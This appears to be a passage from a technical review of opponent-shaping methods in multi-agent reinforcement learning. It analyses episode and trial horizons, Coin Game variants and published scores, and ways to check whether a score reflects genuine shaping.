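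A 16-step episode of the Coin Game gives players fewer than 16 chances to retaliate. On a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around, a player needs 1.4 steps on average to reach a coin that appears on a random cell. If one coin is on the board at a time and each player takes only its own colour, the players can collect about eleven coins in an episode, or five or six each. If a player takes the other's coin in the second half of the episode, the other can retaliate perhaps two or three times. If it does so at the end, the other can retaliate only by remembering it in the next episode. With two coins on the board, one for each player, the number of coins they can collect roughly doubles.

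Players also have a reason to defect in a known last round, but only if they can tell which round they are in. A memory-one policy can't, because its only input is the previous round's moves, whereas a recurrent network can count rounds. In the finite matrix games of Khan and colleagues, the naive learner used a tabular policy and Shaper used a recurrent network, so only Shaper could have waited until the last round to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma of Meulemans and colleagues, both players used recurrent networks. Defecting only in the last round gains an average of 0.1 points per round in a ten-round episode, compared with 0.01 in a hundred-round episode.

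Hiding when an episode will end removes the incentive to defect near the end. In the Coins game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test environments, an episode lasts at least 300 steps and then has a small chance of ending every 100 steps. The stated chance is 0.05%, which would make an average episode last about 200,000 steps. The intended probability is more likely 0.05, which gives an average of roughly 2,300 steps.

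In a matrix game, the experimenter can end the episode with a probability of 4% after each round. This gives a player the same incentives as a discount factor of γ = 0.96 in a game that never ends, and the average episode lasts 25 rounds. The learner's discount factor should then be 1. If it stays at 0.96, it combines with the 96% chance of continuing to give a discount of about 0.92 per round, and the effective length falls to about 13 rounds.

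### Short trials reward quick exploitation

In the last episode of a trial, a shaper has no future rewards to consider, so its best option is to maximize its reward against the co-player's current policy. This doesn't cause defection to spread back to earlier episodes, as it does between rounds within an episode, because a naive learner responds to the rewards it has received and can't anticipate the final episode. The shaper therefore still benefits from shaping the learner in the early episodes.

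In the 20-episode trials of Meulemans and colleagues, naive learners playing against COALA-PG agents rarely defected at first, and the COALA-PG agents exploited them towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less. The COALA-PG agents would look cooperative to an experimenter who scored only the first few episodes and exploitative to one who scored only the last few.

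An agent that exploits its opponent late in a trial isn't always doing so because it knows the trial is about to end. Against a naive learner, DUOS earned 4.39 points per round in the last match and 3.96 over the whole trial. But it had trained on trials of 100 matches, and Lee and colleagues stopped the test after 50. Extending the test to 100 matches would show whether the learner recovers.

Trial length also affects which agent scores highest. An early version of DUOS, before its extra training against agents built to exploit it, came third of nine in the prisoner's dilemma tournament after 10 matches and first after 50. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues compared a variant of DUOS that had trained only against itself with a version of M-FOS trained for self-play. DUOS started each trial with a random policy and scored almost nothing in the first few episodes, but it scored more than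 M-FOS in the episodes after the tenth. Over the full 16 episodes the two were level, at 0.075 and 0.073 per step. M-FOS would clearly have won if the trial had lasted ten episodes, and DUOS would probably have won a trial of fifty.

The training objective can include a preference of this kind. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS to maximise an average over four horizons, of 10, 25, 50 and 100 matches, so that it would adapt quickly without performing worse later. Because the early matches fall inside all four horizons and the late ones inside only one, each policy from the first ten updates counts 16 times as much as each policy after the fiftieth.

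Some methods act too slowly for a short trial to detect their effect. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, introduced the Reciprocator, an ordinary reinforcement learner with an extra reward for responding in kind to others.

1. The Reciprocator estimates how much each of the co-player's actions changed its expected return, compared with what the co-player would do on average in that situation.
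2. It adds this influence to a running balance and subtracts its own influence on the co-player, so that a debt, once repaid, stops attracting rewards or punishments.
3. At each step it receives the previous balance multiplied by the influence of its current action on the co-player. Helping a co-player that has helped, or harming one that has harmed, therefore earns a bonus.

The co-player then learns from experience that helpful actions bring it higher rewards. This takes many updates, and both agents are learning from scratch at the same time. The Reciprocator also updates its estimates of average behaviour only every few episodes, using several past episodes, because a co-player could otherwise manipulate the estimates. Lee and colleagues note that the method's effect appeared after about 25 episodes in the original experiments, but their Coin Game trial has only 16. The Reciprocator came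 last of five in that trial, with −0.559 per step, and they flagged the result. A low score is not evidence against a method if the trial ends before the method takes effect.

Zhou and colleagues object to the usual trial for another reason. M-FOS needs a co-player that the experimenter can reset for each trial, which they consider unrealistic when the co-player is partly an adversary. Two agents that learn alongside each other have only one trial, with no scheduled end.

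### Experiments that changed the horizon

Khan and colleagues tested how episode length interacts with memory in matching pennies. Using episodes of 2 rounds and of 100 rounds, they compared Shaper with a version whose memory they cleared after every episode, which leaves it with history but no context.

| Episode length | Shaper | Shaper with its memory cleared each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.5 | 0.0 |
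| 100 rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a two-round episode, an agent sees only one move by the co-player before making its own last move. One move reveals almost nothing about the co-player's current policy, so only an agent that remembers earlier episodes can win. In a hundred rounds, a memory-one co-player faces each of its four situations about 25 times, which is enough to estimate its move probability in each to within about 0.1. The agent can then work out the policy afresh in every episode. Long episodes therefore can't show whether an agent uses context from earlier episodes, because the current episode's history gives it the same information.

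Khan and colleagues label the weaker version "w/o History" in the results table but "w/o Context" in the text and the figure. The second label fits the procedure. Shaper's score of 0.5 at 100 rounds is also well below its 0.9 in the main matching-pennies experiment, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

Their test with a co-player that stops learning after two episodes changes the horizon in another way. Shaper, which had not met such a co-player in training, scored −0.8, and the other agent scored −1.25. A constant defector earns about −1 per round against random policies that never change, so Shaper did slightly better than that baseline and the other agent did worse. The baseline is only approximate, because two updates will have moved the co-players somewhat from where they started.

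It is unclear which agent scored −1.25. The results table lists it as Shaper without context, but the experiment's description and figure compare Shaper with The Good Shepherd, which kept playing its shaping strategy after the co-player stopped learning. The co-player is also frozen so early that the agent has almost no time to shape it first. Freezing it later, for instance halfway through the trial, would test whether an agent can give up a shaping strategy that has been working.

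Lee and colleagues tested a Shaper agent trained on 100 matches of 100 rounds. It averaged 3.63 points per round in that format and 2.67 in their own format of 50 matches of 20 rounds, so the change of format alone reduced its reward by about a quarter. Three agents trained directly in the shorter format averaged 2.97, which recovers less than a third of the loss. The training budget may explain some of the remaining gap, but a shorter trial also gives a shaper less time to profit from a learner. Papers therefore need to report both the training format and the testing format with each score.

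The remaining experiment tests whether shaped outcomes last. Khan and colleagues let the naive learners keep adapting to the trained shapers until rewards settled, for 5,000 episodes in the Coin Game (about eight times the usual trial length) and 1,000 in the grid worlds (twice the usual length). The table gives the reward per episode, with the shaper's first.

| Agent | Coin Game, usual trial | Coin Game, 5,000 episodes | Grid-world prisoner's dilemma, usual trial | Grid-world prisoner's dilemma, 1,000 episodes |
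|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 5.21, −4.84 | 22.44, 21.49 | 21.94, 22.40 |
| M-FOS | 3.13, 2.27 | 3.12, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 14.69, 24.93 |
| The Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 5.38, −3.31 | 16.16, 24.35 | 15.43, 25.43 |
| Two naive learners | 0.47, 0.26 | 0.44, 0.31 | 5.56, 5.56 | 5.56, 5.56 |

None of the shaped outcomes collapsed in the longer trials. In the Coin Game, Shaper's co-player was worse off after 5,000 episodes than in the usual trial, although a learner might be expected to find some escape in that time. In the grid world, all three shapers lost between 0.5 and 0.8 points and their co-players gained about 1. These shifts are within roughly one standard deviation across runs, but they all favor the co-players, as they would if the learners were slowly finding better replies, and a run of 1,000 episodes is too short to tell whether they were.

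Some of the extended results in this check may be copies of the original results. The means match to two decimals for every agent in grid-world matching pennies and for the naive learners in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma. Separate runs would normally differ at least slightly.

### A procedure for testing horizons

1. Count the chances to respond in one episode and the steps between them, and choose γ to match. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, γᵈ should be well above one half for the typical gap d.
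2. Run the same agents with several episode lengths, such as 2, 20 and 100 rounds in a matrix game, and clear the shaper's memory between episodes in half of the runs. The gap between the two halves at the shortest length measures what context contributes.
3. Score every agent after several trial lengths, for instance 10, 50 and 100 episodes, and give the ranking at each. If a method takes 25 episodes to work, no trial in the comparison should stop at 16.
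4. End episodes at random, with the learner's own discount set to 1, and compare the results with those from a fixed length. A drop in defection near the end shows how much of it depended on knowing the last round.
5. Draw the trial length at random as well, in training and in testing. A shaper that still exploits its co-player is then not relying on the final episode.
6. Fix the shaper's parameters and extend the trial to several times its training length, until both players' rewards are flat. In grid worlds the cost of compute may limit this to a few runs.
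7. Plot both players' reward for every episode of the trial, and report the average over the whole trial separately from the average over the last few episodes.

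## The Coin Game: rules, versions and reported scores

In the Coin Game, unlike in matrix games, cooperating takes a sequence of moves rather than one labelled choice. The game keeps the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma and has become the usual second test for a shaper. Its scores are hard to compare because researchers use the same name for several different games and report results in different units.

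One step of the game goes as follows.

1. A red player and a blue player stand on a small grid, usually 3×3. The edges wrap around, so a player who walks off one side reappears on the opposite side.
2. Both players move at the same time, each to a neighbouring cell. Some versions also let a player stay where it is.
3. A player who lands on a coin collects it and gains 1 point, whatever the coin's colour.
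4. If the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.
5. A new coin appears on a random cell.

A player cooperates by taking only coins of its own colour and defects by taking every coin it can reach.

### Origin

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the Coin Game to test a version of tit-for-tat for settings where no single move counts as defection. Its agent, amTFT, learns two policies in advance, one that maximises both players' total reward and one that maximises only its own. During play, it estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When that gain passes a threshold, amTFT plays selfishly for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

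Lerer and Peysakhovich used a 5×5 board and training games that lasted 500 steps on average. Agents trained selfishly took every coin, while agents trained on the total reward took only their own. Some results are reported as differences between pairings, from which the four payoffs can be calculated. Two cooperators earned 68 points each, and two defectors earned 2 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned 109, and the cooperator lost 56. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Two amTFT agents earned 63 each, and an amTFT agent that met a defector lost only 14.

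A further experiment trained a selfish learner against a partner with a fixed policy. The learner learned to cooperate with amTFT but to exploit a partner that always cooperated. This was shaping by a fixed policy, although the paper does not use the term "shaping".

Foerster and colleagues adopted the game for LOLA in the same year, as a harder alternative to the prisoner's dilemma. A policy in the Coin Game is a deep recurrent network, so no formula gives the exact return of a pair of policies, and LOLA had to estimate its gradients from sampled play. The researchers also used the game to test LOLA when it had to infer the co-player's policy from the co-player's moves.

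### Why indiscriminate collecting averages zero

Suppose the red player takes x coins per step, the blue player takes y, and both ignore colour. On average, half of the coins blue takes are red, and red loses 2 points for each of them, so red earns x − 2 × (y/2) = x − y per step. Blue earns y − x. Both average zero if they are equally fast, and otherwise the faster player gains what the slower one loses.

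For any pair of policies, the sum of the two players' scores is the number of own-colour pickups minus the number of other-colour pickups. A player who takes a coin of its own colour adds 1 to this total. When a player takes the other's coin, it gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so the total falls by 1. If a paper reports both scores, readers can therefore check whether the players cooperated at all.

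### One name, several games

The versions that shaping researchers use differ in ways that change the scores.

| Source | Grid | Coins on the grid | Steps per episode | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5×5 | Coins of both colours appear periodically | 500 on average, random end | Test games have a fixed length |
| Foerster and colleagues | 3×3 | One, with a random colour each time | More than 50 | A bug in the code gives every tie to red |
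| Zhao and colleagues | 3×3 | One, with alternating colours | 50 | Both players collect a coin they reach together |
| Lu and colleagues | 3×3 | Not stated | 16, of which 15 pay | Four moves |
| Khan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | 3×3 | Two, one of each colour | 16, of which 15 pay | Five moves, including staying; both players collect a tied coin |

Khan and colleagues also varied what the players see. In one variant, a player sees the whole grid from a fixed viewpoint, and in the other, it sees the grid centred on itself. The papers also report scores in different units. Lu and colleagues add up rewards over a whole trial, Khan and colleagues report reward per episode, and Lee and colleagues report reward per rewarded step.

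Other papers use the name, or a similar one, for games that differ more from the original. *VS-Bench* (2025) tests vision-language models on a "Coin Dilemma" with a 5×5 board and two coins. The multi-agent CoinGame in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* is a hidden-role game on a 5×5 grid with 30-step episodes. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), two teams of language-model agents play on separate private grids, and each player must work out its teammate's preferred colour from the board.

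*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) stays closer to the original but replaces the wrap-around edges with walls. It also calculates payoffs assuming that someone takes a coin at every step: 0.5 each for two cooperators, 0 each for two defectors and 1.5 for a defector who meets a cooperator. The 1.5 looks too high, because the 0.5 implies one coin per step and a player can't earn more than 1 point from one coin.

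### What simple policies earn

A score is hard to interpret without the scores of simple policies in the same version. Zhao and colleagues give one such score for the one-coin game, a maximum of 1/3 per step for each of two cooperators. The other nonzero figures in the table are estimates from the rules, not published results.

| Policies | One coin, alternating colours | Two coins, five moves |
|---|---|---|
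| Each takes only its own colour | 0.33 each | 0.6 to 0.69 each |
| Both take every coin | 0 each | 0 each |
| One takes every coin, the other only its own colour | About 0.6 and −0.3 | About 0.8 for the player who takes every coin |

In the one-coin version, if a new coin never lands on its owner's cell, it is one step away half of the time and two steps away otherwise, or 1.5 steps on average. If both players cooperate, they take turns, so each collects one coin every three steps. If one player defects, it still collects its own coin in 1.5 steps, but both players race for the cooperator's coin. The race takes about 1.25 steps, and each player reaches the coin in time in about three races out of four, counting ties for both. Over the two coins, the defector earns 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and the cooperator earns 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75. Dividing by the total of 2.75 steps gives 0.64 and −0.27 per step.

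In the two-coin version, each player always has a coin of its own to chase. A coin on a random cell is one step away with probability 5/9, since a player can collect a coin on its own cell by staying, and two steps away otherwise. The average is 13/9 steps, so a cooperator collects about 9/13 = 0.69 coins per step. Stopping after 15 steps that count for reward barely changes this. Treating the two searches as separate causes a larger error, because both coins sometimes land on the same cell, and whoever arrives then takes both, which adds nothing to the pair's total. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 0.6.

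The two versions also differ in how much a player gains by defecting. With one coin, a player has nothing else to collect while the coin is the other's colour, so it loses no time by taking it, and defecting on a cooperator adds about 0.3 points per step. With two coins, going for the other's coin delays the player in reaching its own. The nearer coin is about 1.2 steps away, so a player who takes everything collects about 0.8 coins per step, only 0.1 to 0.2 more than it would by cooperating. A method that learns to cooperate with two coins has therefore done so under a weaker incentive to defect.

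### M-FOS in reward per step

Lu and colleagues compared M-FOS only with PPO, the naive learner. They left out LOLA-DiCE (a later form of LOLA) and another shaping method because earlier work had found that neither achieved much even in a simplified Coin Game with a fully cooperative reward. Lee and colleagues, who reran the released code, treat the published scores as totals over 240 rewarded steps.

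| Player | Co-player | Published total | Reward per paid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | PPO | 44.26 | 0.18 |
| PPO | M-FOS | −24.62 | −0.10 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 20.56 | 0.09 |
| PPO | PPO | 4.25 | 0.02 |

Lu and colleagues don't state how many coins were on the grid, so the scores need to be compared with two benchmarks for full cooperation. With one coin, full cooperation scores about 0.33. With two coins and only four moves, none of which is staying still, a player must step off a coin that appears under it and step back. Reaching a coin therefore takes 14/9 steps on average, and full cooperation scores at most about 0.64.

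M-FOS agents playing each other therefore earned about a quarter of the cooperative reward under the first reading and about an eighth under the second. Lu and colleagues describe this as good performance in self-play, and it is more than two PPO learners earned. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two M-FOS agents cooperated almost fully.

The score is also consistent with quite different behaviour. In total, the two M-FOS agents made about 41 more own-colour pickups than other-colour pickups in 240 steps. If they collected coins at the cooperative pace, roughly 57% to 63% of those coins were their own colour. But they could also have collected fewer coins, nearly all of them their own colour. Publishing the number of pickups alongside the score would distinguish the two cases.

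Against PPO, M-FOS earned more than PPO learners earn from each other. Its score and PPO's sum to about +20, so the pair took more own-colour coins than other-colour ones. Lu and colleagues also show that the PPO agent's share of own-colour coins rises over the trial. Both results are consistent with shaping, but M-FOS's 0.18 per step is less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and far less than a defector earns from a cooperator.

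The result also changed when Lee and colleagues ran the same code three times. M-FOS scored 70.89 and the naive learner −75.00, or 0.30 and −0.31 per step. The scores sum to about −4, close to what two indiscriminate collectors would produce. M-FOS scored higher than in the original paper, but the pair no longer cooperated. In the version with two coins and five moves, M-FOS scored between 76 and 114 over three further runs, an average of 0.41 per step. Three runs of M-FOS's self-play training with the original code gave 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42, and only the last was close to the published 20.56.

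### POLA, LOLA and the original LOLA scores

Zhao and colleagues compared POLA with LOLA-DiCE in the one-coin game, using recurrent networks and 2,000 parallel games. POLA agents mostly took their own colour and came close to the maximum score of 1/3 per step. LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin, and their later training was very unstable. Zhao and colleagues tried eight values of the learning rate that LOLA assumes for its co-player and got similar results.

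The trained agents then played against a scripted defector that takes the shortest path to any coin. POLA scored close to 0, the best score possible against such a player, whereas an unconditional cooperator would have scored about −0.3. So POLA agents cooperated with each other but not with a defector. When they had to infer the co-player's policy from its moves, they cooperated slightly less.

This seems to contradict the original LOLA paper, in which LOLA agents learned to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies. At a given collection pace, players who take their own colour a share s of the time earn a fraction 2s − 1 of the reward for full cooperation. The 80% result therefore corresponds to only about 60% of that reward, and the 60% result to about 20%.

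In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues explain why nobody should compare their LOLA scores directly with the original ones.

1. The original code contained bugs. One of them gave every tie to the red player, and Zhao and colleagues say that these bugs make the original results irreproducible.
2. They used LOLA-DiCE, which estimates the gradients in a different way from the original LOLA.
3. Their episodes were shorter, to save memory and computing time.
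4. Their networks were larger and of a different recurrent type, which can represent more policies but may be harder to train.

The tie bug could badly distort results by making one of two players with the same policy look like a successful exploiter. Two greedy players who reach a coin together end up on the same cell, so they are equally far from the next coin and tie again. If red wins every tie, it then collects every coin, gaining 1 point per coin while blue loses 1 point per coin on average. The average of the two scores would still be zero and the share of own-colour coins would still be 50%, so the problem would not show up in either of the measures that Foerster and colleagues plotted.

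Since all four things changed at once, the comparison doesn't show which of them made LOLA fail. The bug may have helped the original agents, or LOLA may perform poorly with larger networks, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Running the original algorithm and network on the corrected game would separate these explanations. No single Coin Game experiment compares all the main methods. Zhao and colleagues did not test M-FOS, whose code was not yet public. Lu and colleagues did not test LOLA, and the Coin Game tournament of Lee and colleagues includes neither LOLA nor POLA.

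*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) fixed the policies of trained POLA agents and paired them with Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that chooses each move by simulating many continuations of the game. The planner exploited the POLA agents, earning more than it would have by cooperating fully. POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, so an opponent that optimises for longer can find weaknesses that POLA never trained against.

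Their own method trains an agent against a "detective", a network that learns to approximate the best reply to whatever policy it faces. To predict the agent's reactions, the detective simulates each of its own possible moves followed by random play, and records the return. The agent then learns by differentiating through the detective's choices, much as LOLA differentiates through a learning step. Against the resulting agent, the planner's best reply was to cooperate fully. Testing against a scripted defector therefore shows only that an agent retaliates against the crudest form of defection, and a test of reciprocity in the Coin Game should also include an opponent that searches for its best reply.

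## Checking whether a Coin Game score comes from shaping

Skill, blocked learning and unconditional cooperation can each produce a good score in the Coin Game without any shaping. Khan and colleagues concluded that the game is inadequate for testing shaping when cooperation takes a sequence of moves. The game is still widely used, so readers of Coin Game results need to know how each of these explanations arises and which check would rule it out. Most of the evidence comes from the version with two coins and 15 rewarded steps, in which two full cooperators each earn roughly 0.6 per step, or 9 per episode.

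### Reading past moves off the board

Against naive learners in the Coin Game, the Good Shepherd averaged 5.44 points per episode and its co-player −4.17, while Shaper averaged 4.63 and its co-player −3.35. The Good Shepherd scored higher even though it has no memory, which should make it hard to reciprocate because it can't track who took which coin. It is a feedforward network with 688 parameters that chooses each move from the current board alone, whereas Shaper has 2,272 parameters and remembers the whole trial.

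Khan and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the current board often shows what the players have just done. Their example is a board with both players and a coin on the same square, which gives away a defection:

1. A player collects any coin on the square where it lands or stays, so a coin under a player must have appeared there during the last step.
2. A new coin appears only when someone has just collected one of the same colour.
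3. Both players are now on the same square, so whoever collected that coin did so there, and the other player collected it too.
4. The coin's colour belongs to only one of them, so the other has just defected.

Without shaping, this board should appear only at the start of an episode, when the game places everything at random. The paper puts the chance of that at 0.12%, which it describes as the chance that all the objects start on one square. Lee and colleagues, who use the same implementation, specify that the two players and two coins are placed independently on the nine squares, so all four share a square with probability 1/729, or 0.14%. But this board needs only the two players and one coin on the same square. The players share a square with probability 1/9, and at least one coin joins them with probability 1 − (8/9)² = 17/81. The combined probability is 17/729, or 2.3%, about 19 times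 the published figure. For one particular coin the chance is 1/81, or 1.2%, so a misplaced decimal point may explain the discrepancy.

The correction makes little difference to the argument. About one episode in 43 opens with this false alarm. When both players collect the same coin, its replacement lands under them one time in nine. If two greedy players collide over a coin twice per episode, a true signal appears about once in 4.5 episodes, roughly ten times as often as a false one.

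The same arithmetic suggests that this one board can't account for the Good Shepherd's whole score, since most episodes never reach it. The players' positions probably provide weaker evidence much more often. For example, a player standing beside the other's coin and far from its own was probably heading there on purpose.

An experimenter can train a memoryless agent on the same budget as the shaper. If it matches the shaper's score, the score is no evidence that the shaper used its memory, although both agents may still have shaped their co-players. The experimenter can also make new coins appear only on empty squares and retrain the memoryless agent. If its score falls, it had been relying on the cue of coins appearing under the players. A larger board also weakens this cue. On Lerer and Peysakhovich's 5×5 board, a replacement coin would land under the players after one in 25 shared pickups.

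The size of the Good Shepherd's lead over Shaper is uncertain. Khan and colleagues also publish medians of 4.48 for the Good Shepherd and 3.46 for Shaper. The mean and median of a sample can't differ by more than its standard deviation, but Shaper's differ by 1.17 and its stated standard deviation is 0.66. The means and medians therefore can't summarise the same runs. The Good Shepherd has the higher mean and the higher median, so it is safe to conclude that memory gave Shaper no advantage.

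### Starving a beginner of coins

A shaper keeps improving throughout its training, but in every trial it faces a new co-player that has never played, so a practised shaper can stop its co-player from learning. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues changed the game and added two checks.

Switching to an egocentric view, centred on the player, let beginners learn to collect coins even against a practised opponent. This probably helped because the grid's edges wrap around, so only relative positions matter. Two players and two coins can occupy the nine squares in 9⁴ = 6,561 ways, but a player who is always at the centre of its own view has only 9³ = 729 arrangements to learn, a ninth as many.

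To confirm that new learners could learn the game, the researchers trained them against an already trained naive learner and two scripted players, "Good Greedy" and "Evil Greedy". They counted a learner as competent if it collected about as many coins as one trained beside a stationary player. In the egocentric game, the learners eventually collected roughly as many coins per episode as their opponents.

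Their other check measures how much an agent gains from skill alone. They took one agent from a pair of naive learners that had trained together, froze it, and trained a beginner against it. The frozen agent earned 0.70 per episode and the beginner −0.30, whereas two naive learners that train together earn 0.47 and 0.26. Prior training therefore added about 0.2 points, far too little to explain Shaper's 4.63. The check does cast doubt on whether M-FOS trained with PPO was shaping its co-player. It earned 0.94 and its co-player −0.23, hardly different from the frozen agent's result given standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 across runs. Only the version of M-FOS trained with evolution strategies, a method that perturbs the whole policy at random and keeps what works, scored clearly higher, at 3.13.

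A frozen naive learner has learned to collect coins but has had no reason to learn how to keep them from a beginner. A shaper that has trained against thousands of beginners may be much better at that. The experimenter therefore needs to count the coins the co-player collects against the shaper itself, split by colour. The scores alone are ambiguous, as Shaper's result illustrates. If Shaper collects eight coins per episode, both rows of the table give exactly 4.63 for Shaper and −3.35 for the learner.

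| Share of Shaper's coins in its own colour | Learner's coins of its own colour | Learner's coins of Shaper's colour | What the learner looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.0 | 1.7 | Collects few coins, with a mild preference for its own colour |
| One quarter | 7.0 | 1.7 | Collects as many coins as Shaper, four-fifths of them its own colour |

The upper row describes a learner that has barely learned the game, while the lower row describes a competent player that has come to leave Shaper's coins alone. Khan and colleagues judged the learner competent from its coin counts. They also found that Shaper took its own colour only about a quarter of the time in the situation it reached more and more often. The lower row is therefore closer to what happened.

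Starvation better explains the scores in a shorter trial by Lee and colleagues, who gave a PPO naive learner 16 episodes against Shaper, compared with 600 in the original experiment. Shaper averaged 0.534 per step and the learner −0.754, or about 8 and −11 per episode. At a greedy collector's pace, Shaper could have taken at most about 12 coins per episode, which means the learner took no more than four if it ignored colour. A player who moves at random lands on a coin about 3.3 times in 15 steps, so this learner may never have played much better than random.

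### Cooperation without any response

Two agents that always take only coins of their own colour earn the full cooperative reward, so a high share of own-colour coins in self-play is weak evidence of reciprocity and no evidence of shaping.

Some training objectives directly produce this behaviour. If both players receive the sum of their rewards, a coin of a player's own colour is worth 1 and any other coin is worth −1, so each player should take only its own coins whatever the other does, and there is no longer a dilemma. Success in a Coin Game with such a reward, like the simplified version that Lu and colleagues mention, would not be evidence of shaping, but that version is a good preliminary test. An agent that fails it can't tell the coins apart or can't reach them, so its failure in the real game isn't evidence of how it handles the incentives. For a related reason, Zhao and colleagues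 left out methods that change the learning objective. Such methods can in principle learn to cooperate unconditionally, which is usually a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better.

POLA agents scored close to 0 against Zhao and colleagues' scripted defector, a test that identifies unconditional cooperators. But an agent that takes every coin also scores 0 against the defector, so the test works only in combination with others. The table gives the expected rewards per step in the one-coin version that Zhao and colleagues used.

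| Agent under test | Against a copy of itself | Against a scripted defector | Against a scripted cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes only its own colour | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.33 |
| Always takes every coin | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Reciprocates | 0.33 | About 0 | 0.33 |
| Reciprocates, but exploits players who never retaliate | 0.33 | About 0 | Up to 0.64 |

Only the scripted cooperator separates the last two kinds of agent. The published POLA test didn't include one, so POLA could be either.

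*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports a league of fixed policies, in which ten separately trained copies of each method played ten copies of every other for 50 episodes of 16 steps. The league included Advantage Alignment, POLA, M-FOS, LOQA (an earlier method that shapes through estimates of how much the co-player values each action) and three simple players, which always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with the player that always cooperated, and the player that always defected couldn't exploit them. LOQA agents behaved similarly, so both methods belong in the third row of the table.

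The agents don't learn during such a league, so it tests reciprocity and can't show shaping. Its scores are also harder to interpret because the paper gives the penalty for losing a coin as 3 points instead of the usual 2. This may be a mistake in the text. If the code does use 3, two players who take every coin each lose an average of half a point per coin they collect, so mutual defection no longer scores 0.

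Duque and colleagues also tested which part of their training rule produces which behaviour. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes a move more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the move turned out than the learner's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces this number with

A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

- A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage at step t, and A²ₜ is the co-player's.
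- The sum adds up the agent's advantages over all earlier steps k, so it is positive if the game has gone well for the agent so far.
- γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the added term.

The sign of the added term depends on how well the agent has done and on how the move affects the co-player, which gives four cases.

| How the game has gone for the agent | Effect of the move on the co-player | The added term makes the move | Name of the case |
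|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Good | More likely | Cooperative |
| Well | Bad | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Badly | Good | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Badly | Bad | More likely | Spiteful |

The researchers switched off different cases and entered the resulting agents in a larger league, in which each pair played 32 games. This is a good way to test whether cooperation depends on retaliation. Without the vengeful and spiteful cases, the added term does not train an agent to stop helping a player who harms it. Such an agent should look as cooperative as the full method in self-play but do worse against the constant defector, so self-play alone would not reveal the difference.

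Scripted players show how an agent responds to extremes. Khan and colleagues used a finer measurement, which sorts an agent's behaviour by who last took whose coin. Each player's most recent coin in the episode was its own colour (C) or the other's colour (D), or the player hasn't taken one yet (S). In each of the nine resulting situations, the experimenter measures how often the agent's next coin is its own colour. This rate is high in all nine for an unconditional cooperator and about one half in all nine for a player who ignores colour. For a reciprocator, it is high when the co-player last took a coin of the co-player's own colour and low when the co-player last took one of the agent's colour.

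Shaper fits none of these patterns. It took its own colour 15% of the time when neither player had a coin yet, and 25% of the time when only the co-player had taken a coin, and that coin was the co-player's own colour. Khan and colleagues interpret the low opening rate as probing for weakness and the higher rate as a response to a cooperative co-player. The ten-point difference modestly supports that reading. They also report that early in the trial, Shaper was the only player with a coin slightly more often after taking its own colour (18%) than after taking the co-player's (15%). Later, after defecting on a cooperative co-player, Shaper still took its own colour about a quarter of the time. They explain this as an occasional reward that stops the co-player from turning to pure defection.

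If these rates are shares of the coins that Shaper collected, they are all well below one half, so Shaper was seeking out the co-player's coins. A coin of either colour earns Shaper 1 point, and leaving its own coin on the board risks a loss of 2. The preference gains Shaper nothing in the short run, so it probably benefits Shaper through its effect on the learner, which makes it better evidence of shaping than the score.

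### Ordinary learners with good scores

In the matrix games, DUOS applies a learned rule that can change its policy in any direction. The Coin Game has too many states for that, so Lee and colleagues used a simpler rule that outputs one multiplier between −1 and 1 for each of the same nine situations. The multiplier scales an ordinary policy-gradient step. If every multiplier is 1, the agent is a plain policy-gradient learner.

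After training, every multiplier lay between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS had become a naive learner in this game, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute this to the form of the rule, which can only shrink or reverse a step. DUOS still came third of five in their Coin Game tournament and had the best normalised self-play score. The tournament scores in the table are rewards per step, averaged over the other entrants.

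| Entrant | Tournament score | Score without the Reciprocator | Normalised self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 0.334 | 0.231 | 0.000 |
| M-FOS | 0.194 | 0.070 | 0.774 |
| DUOS | 0.048 | −0.087 | 1.000 |
| Naive learner (PPO) | −0.289 | −0.472 | 0.900 |
| Reciprocator | −0.559 | – | 0.954 |

DUOS's score is positive only because of the Reciprocator, the weakest entrant, and drops below zero without it. Its result against the PPO naive learner is more worrying for the game as a test. DUOS earned 0.230 per step and the PPO learner −0.216, a lead of about 0.45 with no shaper on either side. M-FOS's published lead over a PPO learner, in a slightly different version of the game, was 0.28. One naive learner can evidently beat another by that much just by learning faster. A shaper's lead over a naive learner therefore needs to be compared with the lead of a second, well-tuned naive learner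 that uses a different algorithm.

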